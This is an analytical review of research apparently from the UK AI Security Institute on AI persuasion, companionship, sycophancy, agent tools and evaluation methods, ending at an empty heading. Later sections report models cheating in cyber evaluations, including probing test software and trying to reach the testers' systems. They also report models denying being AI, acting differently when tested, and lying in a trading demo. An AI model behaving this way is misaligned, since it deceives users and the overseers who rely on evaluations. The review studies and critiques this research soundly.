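The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to ask about their views at length before arguing, was less effective than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

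Personalisation had the smallest effect. In some conversations, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the training used details such as age, education and party. No version added more than one point. This is evidence against the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to each person, although even half a point could matter to a campaign that reached millions.

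The number of factual claims in a conversation helps explain these results. With the facts instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and with other instructions it made fewer than ten. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all the versions the researchers tested.

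This is probably also part of why training can matter more than scale, since training can directly change how many claims a model makes. But it can't be the whole reason, because the reward model led the open-weight models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 points of the models' 2.3-point gain.

The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the levers. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, rising to 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the position. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, a co-author, giving a similar figure of 25 points for "opposition voters". The figures for opponents describe the best combination used on the people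 whose views had the most room to change, and are far above the typical effect.

### The trade-off with accuracy

A model that persuades by listing facts may get many of them wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84.

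Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered that share. With the facts instruction, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The reward model reduced accuracy by only 2.2 points.

The pattern had exceptions. Among open-weight models that the researchers prepared in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without changing persuasiveness.

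Inaccurate claims do not seem more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

The conversations that combined the levers contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average conversation. A listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

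Scores for individual models varied between experiments. With the facts instruction, GPT-4.5 was accurate 56% of the time in one experiment and 72% in another, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than a ranking of models. Checking claims one by one also misses selective argument, because a model could score 100 while using only true claims to make a one-sided case.

### Chatbots and the 2024 election

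The companion study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), examined whether chatbots misinform people who use them to look things up. The researchers first surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. In that survey, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research politics or current affairs.

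The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes its 13% figure as the share of voters who used chatbots for information directly relevant to their electoral choice. The survey question was broader, covering any current affairs or political issue in the previous four weeks, with the election as one example. When asked separately where they had found out about politics, only 9% of people chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. Both figures may be right, since someone who asked a chatbot one question might not think of it as a source. But because the first question was so broad, the share of voters who used AI to help them decide how to vote could be well below 13%.

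The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people. In the first, 1,147 participants used either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after, they rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false. The two topics each participant did not research served as a comparison.

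Chatbots and search both increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the average gain in knowledge was 0.26, and the difference between the two tools was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

This is good evidence against a large difference, but it does not show that the two tools are equally good. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the interval extends beyond that range in both directions. The data are still consistent with chatbots having an advantage half the size of the average gain. The clearest difference was in how long the research took, about 18 minutes for chatbot users and 20 for search users.

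American studies have found similar results. Taylor and Richey found in *AI chatbots and political learning* that people learned roughly as much from ChatGPT as from Google about crime rates and vaccine safety. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures. Those voters answered in-depth questions better than voters who used an ordinary digital guide.

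Most of the models in the institute's trials could not search the web. Many search engines now add AI summaries, so a search engine without a chatbot is less typical than it was. Luettgau and colleagues also left out models known for a strong political slant, so the results may not apply to those models.

### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

The *Science* study used a model that argued for one side, and measured participants' opinions about what the government should do. In the first knowledge trial, participants asked the questions and the chatbot had no instruction to favour an answer. That trial measured belief in statements that are true or false.

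Someone who hears five true arguments for a policy and none against it in one conversation may end up both better informed and more supportive of it. In the knowledge trials, doing research also moved participants towards progressive positions, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A chatbot can therefore influence opinion compared with no research, as in the *Science* study, without influencing it more than a web search does.

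A second knowledge trial, with 1,711 people, seems harder to reconcile with the *Science* study. Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive in some conversations and to flatter the user's existing beliefs in others. Neither version changed people's knowledge or opinions more than ordinary GPT-4o did.

The design may explain this. The persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, and the published analysis has no term for which side that was, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Participants were also looking up facts and could steer the conversation. The trial is therefore weak evidence that persuasive instructions have no effect.

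### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, which tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

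The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the experiment that measured bonus donations, people also gave an average of eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for gaining signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies added 23.7 points.

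The low correlation is limited evidence by itself, because every strategy had a fairly similar effect on signing and small differences are hard to predict. Stronger evidence is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign that wants its supporters to act may therefore need different methods from one that wants to convert opponents, and the methods in the *Science* study apply best to conversion.

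### AI against experienced persuaders

The *Science* study compared models only with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,923 participants with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues and researched them in advance, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

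| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the models' advantage comes from the speed and length of their replies. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

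The result therefore applies more to campaigning by text message than to campaigning door to door. The conversations took place in text between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. In speech, a model would lose much of its speed advantage, and a person might benefit from tone of voice or from already knowing the listener.

The researchers also tested whether the advantage extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had previously raised money for the charity.

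Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This makes the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy more worrying, because people may not discount what a persuasive model says when it makes more errors.

### How long the effects lasted

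In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human persuaders, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months later. By then, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

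One objection to these studies is that participants give the answers they think the researchers want. The lasting part of the effect helps to answer it, because that would be an odd explanation for a difference that appears months after a single chat. But the remaining effect is small, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

### Whether the effects would appear outside paid studies

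The most serious limitation is that the participants were paid and had agreed to talk. Most people do not choose to spend ten minutes debating a policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this in the *Science* paper, citing *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that long, fact-filled conversations may be hard to bring about in real life.

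The average effect on an electorate is roughly the share of voters who have such a conversation multiplied by its average effect on them. If a campaign reached 1% of voters and moved them by nine points, average opinion would shift by 0.09 points, and less than 0.04 points of that shift would remain after a month. To influence a national debate, a campaign would have to reach many more people or concentrate on a small group whose votes or actions matter most.

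People's ordinary political conversations with AI resemble the knowledge trials more than the persuasion experiments. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5% of users' political messages to AI were for seeking information, writing or working with documents. These conversations could still influence opinion if a model's answers consistently favoured one side.

Attitudes to candidates may be harder to change than views on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* of more than 2,000 people before the 2024 American presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is less than half the average effect in the *Science* study, although the two studies used different questions, countries and models.

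Telling people that they are reading AI-generated text may offer little protection against persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos and colleagues) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages labelled as AI-written and those labelled as human-written. A warning about bias had more effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. The warning made the correction 28% less effective, which shows that such warnings can also make people less willing to accept accurate information.

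When the *Science* study appeared, the institute said there was little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI for large-scale malicious persuasion. In their 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public. Those reports establish that people are trying this, but they don't establish that it works as well as it does in experiments.

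The experiments also provide little evidence about people who talk to the same chatbot every day, including those who rely on it for emotional support. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might tire of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

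## Surveys and observations of how people use AI

A survey by the institute found that about a third of UK adults had used AI for emotional support or company, mostly through ordinary chatbots. In a month-long trial, warmer chatbots made people more attached but did not improve their wellbeing. The institute has also studied how AI affects common work tasks, how readily models flatter people or hide that they are machines, and which tools developers publish for AI agents.

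### Emotional support and company

The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 UK adults for its Trends Report. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, and 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary gives the 33% figure as "over a third", which slightly overstates it.

The margin of error from sampling is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people surveyed. For 33% of 2,028 people, it is two percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 31% to 35%.

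That margin covers only chance variation. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but matching can't correct for other differences. The respondents came from Prolific and were signing up for a month of conversations with AI (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*), so they may well use AI more than others of the same age. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have sought emotional support or company from it, so even a modest surplus of them in the sample would make the result too high.

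The survey also left out under-18s, although use was more common among younger adults. The odds of use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old had a little over half the odds of an otherwise similar 30-year-old (0.98³⁰ = 0.55). Kirk and colleagues cite an American report that put AI companion use among teenagers as high as 70%.

Like the institute's election survey, this one counted any use, so the 33% includes people who had looked for comfort from ChatGPT once in a year. Of those who had used AI in this way, 68% had used general-purpose models and only 5% a product designed for companionship. The 4% of all respondents who used AI this way daily, about 80 people, are more relevant to worries about dependence.

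### A companion app's outage

The institute also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. The forum had about 2.5 million members. During one outage of the app, on 10 June, posts rose to over 30 times the usual hourly rate. Many posts during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some people wrote that they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities.

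People who post during an outage are not typical users, because the most attached users are the most likely to notice it quickly and write about it. Users who notice that the app is down and do something else don't show up on the forum. Some of the surge in posts probably came from people asking whether the app was down for everyone, as they would with any popular service.

The forum normally had about 33 posts, apparently per hour, so the peak was roughly 1,000. Even if a different person wrote each of those posts, the writers would make up 0.04% of the members. The institute did not publish the share of posts that described withdrawal. The study therefore shows that some users were distressed, but not how common this was.

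*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found similar accounts from teenagers who had tried to give up Character.AI, but it has the same weakness. Users may also react differently to a permanent loss. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists several such losses, including the closure of the companion app Soulmate and the withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

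### Whether warmer chatbots create attachment

After the survey, 1,996 of the respondents began a randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which participants talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to make five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, and the warmest expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version and to discussing either personal matters or politics.

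In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Over the month, people with warm versions were about six points sadder when each week's conversations ended. They also finished the trial about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level of warmth.

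The warm versions did not improve people's emotional health. The estimated difference from the cold versions was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so any effect over the month was probably very small. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the model less, which they saw as a sign of dependency. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. When they compared people who discussed personal topics with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate was one more person in every 11, or nine points.

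"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because even a small change in each rating could place someone in the group. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid task. Everyone was paid the same, though, so the pay can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions.

A recent survey from outside the institute had more worrying results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but people who were already becoming lonelier may have been the ones who kept using the app.

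The institute's trial is better evidence of cause and effect, and 91% of those who started it finished. But it lasted only a month and mostly involved people who had not sought out an AI companion. Both findings could be right if harm takes longer to appear or mainly affects people who choose to rely on a chatbot.

### Advice and flattery

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues asked 2,302 UK residents to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. In a control group who had talked about their hobbies, 59.5% said the same, a difference of 16 percentage points. Some people in both groups may have said yes because they thought the researchers expected it.

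Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice. But at the follow-up, people who had received personal advice had no better wellbeing than those who had chatted about hobbies. The researchers had also filtered out potentially harmful advice, so the trial does not show that an ordinary chatbot's advice is safe. People don't accept all advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

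Advice can also mislead if the model tells people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Stanford (2026) described a study in *Science* in which agreeable chatbots made people less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but people still preferred those chatbots.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's wording makes a model more sycophantic. They wrote 40 questions without clear answers, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They used a model to turn each question into statements of varying certainty, making 440 prompts in all. Two AI graders scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy, from 0 to 15.

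Questions received almost no sycophantic replies. Sycophancy scores for the other prompts were 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted excessive agreement as sycophantic, since a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. Comparing only statements avoids this problem. Models were more sycophantic when the user expressed a belief than when they made a plain statement, and most sycophantic when the user was convinced.

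The best remedy was to have one model rewrite the statement as a question and another answer it without seeing the original. Asking a single model to do both steps also worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. This is easy to try, but the study did not test whether users make better decisions as a result.

### Whether models admit to being AI

AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to a machine and how models respond. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary situations and collected 3,152 queries in five languages. Only 31% of people asked directly. Others tried questions such as "Are you married?" or asked for a cupcake recipe.

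When people asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. Six speech models did so between 10% and 57% of the time. The other replies included both evasive answers and claims to be human, which the researchers counted separately.

Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut disclosure rates to between 3% and 27% for every model. Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to under 5%. A scammer could easily add such a line, so a model's normal behaviour gives little protection against deliberate deception.

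Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* reports an outside test of eight leading models. All eight hid their identity when told to. When the task rewarded it, seven also claimed to be human without being told to.

### Productivity at work

In January 2026, the UK government acknowledged in its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* that the evidence did not yet answer many of the most important policy questions. A few days later, AISI published *AI and the future of work*, a pilot study that addressed part of this gap. In its randomised trial, 500 people recruited through Prolific did work tasks with or without an early-2025 language model.

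On average, people with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. The results varied by task:

| Type of task | Score | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Specifying technical equipment | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
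| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |

The 61% gain in points per minute is less certain than it looks. The 25% higher score accounts for less than half of it. The rest implies that people with AI took about 22% less time (1 − 1.25/1.61), but the pilot found no statistically significant difference in time across the four tasks.

If each person did one task, each task had only about 60 people per group, so the pilot could easily have missed a real effect. AISI suggested that AI did not help with planning because the task was open-ended. Another possible reason is that the automated graders agreed less well with human markers on that task, which would make a benefit harder to detect.

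Faster or better work on one task doesn't necessarily change a whole business. AI News (2026) reported on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Over 90% of firms had seen no measurable effect of AI on staff numbers in three years, and the changes in productivity were modest. Both results are plausible, since a job contains many tasks and firms take time to reorganise work.

### Tools for AI agents

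The institute also tracks the tools that developers publish for agents. For the Trends Report, it examined over 1,000 finance-related MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services. It used a language model to sort them into five levels by how much they let an agent do. Servers in the top two levels let agents carry out actions such as transferring assets, and their share of new releases grew between December 2024 and July 2025.

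The report's summary claimed that people were increasingly entrusting agents with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers. The data did not show this, because published tools indicate what is available and give only indirect evidence of what people use. A developer can publish a payment tool that nobody installs, and a bank may use private tools that do not appear in public lists. The institute also did not check whether the tools did what their publishers claimed.

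*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) extended the work to 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Publishing has become easier because AI can write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% to 62% over the same period, so some of the growth in supply may reflect easier production more than greater demand.

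Stein used downloads as a closer measure of use. The share of downloads for tools that change something, for example by editing a file or controlling a browser, rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. But download figures were available for only a fifth of the servers, and these figures count installations rather than what an agent did afterwards. One developer may also install the same server on many machines. The study treated each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it.

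Stein's comparison with other sources shows how much the choice of measure matters. These are the shares for computing and mathematical work:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Published tools | 65.8% |
| Tool downloads | 92.0% |
| Use of Anthropic's Claude through its developer interface | 51.7% |
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | 30.4% |

The Comet figure comes from actual use. For *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) had access to hundreds of millions of interactions with the browser and its agent. Browser agent users are not typical of all agent users either, but the gap suggests that downloads greatly overstate how much agents are used for software work.

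Published tools are more useful as an early sign of what agents may soon do. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* describes the project as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which could use such signs to decide where to ask firms for data on actual payments.

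## Can outsiders check the results?

In the institute's founding paper, the UK government argued that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI. Three years later, outsiders can inspect the institute's software, run some of its tests and read detailed accounts of its experiments with people. But they can't repeat most of its tests for dangerous abilities, because the tasks are secret and the institute often uses versions of models that the public can't access.

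### What the institute withholds and what it releases

The institute keeps high-risk tasks secret so that nobody can misuse them and developers can't prepare their models for them. This secrecy also makes the tasks harder for anyone else to check. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, shares the concern about developers. Its *Under the radar?* (2024) examined tests of general-purpose models and, according to IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, found that developers could manipulate or game existing methods.

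These reasons don't explain why the institute often leaves out the models' names. The Trends Report omitted them even where the institute had published them elsewhere. One of its charts on persuasion refers to "Models A and C", although the *Science* paper on the same experiments names the models it used. AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models named the models while keeping the tasks private. Without names, readers of the pooled charts can't tell whether the whole industry improved or one company set every record.

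Outsiders could not repeat many of the tests even if they knew the models' names and the tasks. AISI can turn off filters that stay on for ordinary customers, and it attributes this access to its position as a trusted testing partner. A university using the public version of the same model might get a much lower score. Developers decide who else gets special access, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that this lets them favour research that is less commercially threatening.

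The institute is much more open with its software. Anyone can download Inspect, which runs evaluations, and Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of tests. It has also released ControlArena, for experiments on keeping agents under control, and Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did during a test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, which means many people outside the institute could notice a fault in it. But they still can't check whether the private test questions were fair or the marking guides were correct.

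Public benchmarks give outsiders another partial check. In 2024 the AI Security Institute tried its agent scaffold on GAIA, a public set of tasks for AI assistants. The scaffold scored 25%, against 32% for the best published scaffold and 24% for the next best. Other researchers could repeat that comparison. The scores suggest that the scaffold was good but did not bring out everything the models could do.

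The AI Security Institute says its staff write and approve an evaluation's design and a draft of the report before they receive the model. The institute compares this to preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the results. This makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but outsiders can't compare the plan with the final report unless the institute publishes both.

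Other researchers can test the same conclusion with their own tasks. METR and Lyptus Research did this for cyber and software time horizons and found doubling times close to the institute's. There is much less outside evidence of this kind for the chemistry and biology questions.

### What the error bars leave out

For the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute worked out a model's success rate on each task, usually over ten attempts, and then estimated the uncertainty in the average with this formula:

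standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates (how much they vary from task to task) and n is the number of tasks. If a model averages 50% on 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is 4 points (40 / √100), so a 95% range runs from about 42% to 58%.

More attempts at the same tasks would barely narrow this range. Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error in this example would fall only to 3.9 points, because most of the variation comes from differences between tasks. The institute would need more tasks to reduce the error substantially.

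The formula treats every task as independent. If several tasks test nearly the same skill, a model that can do one can probably do the others, and they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. For groups of equal size, the corrected standard error is approximately:

corrected standard error = (s / √n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for tasks that always give the same result. If the 100 tasks form 20 groups of five with a correlation of 0.6, the standard error rises from 4 points to 7.4. The 95% range then runs from about 36% to 64%, so the original error bar was just over half as long as it should have been.

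Some of the institute's tasks are clearly related. In 2024 it tested models on variants of the same task, such as different problems on a Linux machine. Models also made progress on only one type of that year's university security puzzles, so those results clustered by skill. The Trends Report does not give the correlations between tasks, so readers can't correct its error bars to account for them.

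The formula also fails when a model gets the same result on every task. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of eight tasks, the standard deviation is zero and so is the standard error, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. A model that could solve 31% of such tasks would still fail all eight about one time in 20. This matters for the expert cyber tasks because the institute's comparison set has only eight of them.

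The error bars are too long for readers who want to know only how well the model does on these exact 100 tasks. Differences between tasks don't matter for that question, and the standard error in the example is about 1 point. But the institute makes claims about ability in general, so the larger error is the relevant one.

The institute knows about the problem of related tasks. In May 2025 it introduced HiBayES, a statistical method that accounts for how tasks are grouped. The Trends Report, published seven months later, still used the simpler formula unless otherwise noted in a caption, but it warned readers not to overinterpret small differences.

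### Scores that are too low or too high

In October 2024, the institute's researchers wrote that a good evaluation needs access to fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples. Fourteen months later, the Trends Report said that they often lacked this access. Customers who can fine-tune a model might therefore get more out of it than the testers did. Simple scaffolds and limited computing power also lower the scores.

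Some older scores in the Trends Report may be too high for the dates they are plotted at. For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. The institute acknowledged that this could make progress look slower than it was.

Cheating can also make a score too high. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on models' attempts to cheat in its cyber tests. It defined cheating as reaching a goal through an action that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, and the researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases it missed, but the post doesn't give that estimate.

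The Decoder gives the rates from the institute's charts:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 represents 67 of 475 runs. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so chance could easily explain GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

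The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one task that the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. An impossible task can also make a score too low, because a model that follows the rules will fail it.

The institute wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, no attempts to cheat had gone undetected in its published results. It manually reviews transcripts from all its published capability evaluations, but does not say whether staff read every transcript. If every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had led to an undeserved success, the model's score would have been about 14 points too high. Attempts that both the monitor and the reviewers missed could add to that.

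The review is difficult because what the models write about their actions is of little help. When researchers asked the models about their actions, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. To check the review, outsiders would need the transcripts, which could reveal the private tasks.

### Definitions that change within a report

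The Trends Report sometimes describes the same thing in different ways:

| Subject | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice in cybersecurity | Less than one year's experience | One to three years' experience |
| What doubles every eight months | "Performance" | The length of tasks that models can complete |
| Self-replication | A model copying itself without being told to | Tests of whether it can do so when told to |
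| Biology experts | People with doctorates | People with doctorates or equivalent experience |
| Open-source model | One with public code, parameters and training process | Also used for models with only public parameters |

None of these differences changes a measured score, but some change how readers interpret the scores. According to the summary, models progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. But their success rate on apprentice tasks in late 2023 was so low that they had hardly reached that level. The institute probably used the definition of one to three years, since it gave the same range in July 2026.

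The report also describes the institute's election survey as asking about election topics in the week before the vote, but the question was much broader. Similarly, the subtitle of the cheating study refers to "all of our capability evaluations", but the analysis covers only cyber tests, as the institute's index of posts states.

### The institute's own standard for research on scheming

Some of the most detailed criticism of research like the institute's comes from its own staff. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend.

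The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has four similar weaknesses. It often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies human motives. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and browsed it for the model.

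They also argue that a frightening scenario can make an ordinary result seem alarming. A model told both to finish its work and to shut itself down may sometimes keep working. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver in the same way without anyone seeing it as a threat to humanity.

One objection is that a single example is enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that when a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, that one call can't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake. This is a good answer for claims about how a model tends to behave, but one well-documented success can be enough to show what a model is able to do.

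Their paper drew attention from people who already doubted such research. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the paper showed the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". The paper itself was more careful, saying that scheming might be a real danger and that this was a reason to study it more rigorously.

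The institute has not always met this standard. At the 2023 summit it presented an experiment by Apollo Research in which a model managing a pretend stock portfolio acted on an insider tip 70% of the time, then often lied about it. *Lessons from a Chimp* cites the experiment as an example of a contrived scenario. But the institute had warned that the demonstration could not show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

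The Trends Report says that "in a few cases" models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. It does not give the number of cases, describe any of them or say how often the models' behaviour varied anyway. The institute's researchers had criticised this kind of anecdote five months earlier.

The institute's 2026 studies are better. *Propensity Inference* included the kind of controlled comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues had called for in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Its lead author, Olli Järviniemi, had co-written one of the papers they had criticised. But the study still used settings that the researchers had adjusted until some misbehaviour appeared. In the later investigation of Mythos 5, researchers also attributed "motivated reasoning" to the model without running the control condition that would have best tested that explanation.

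### Whether dependence on companies affects what the institute publishes

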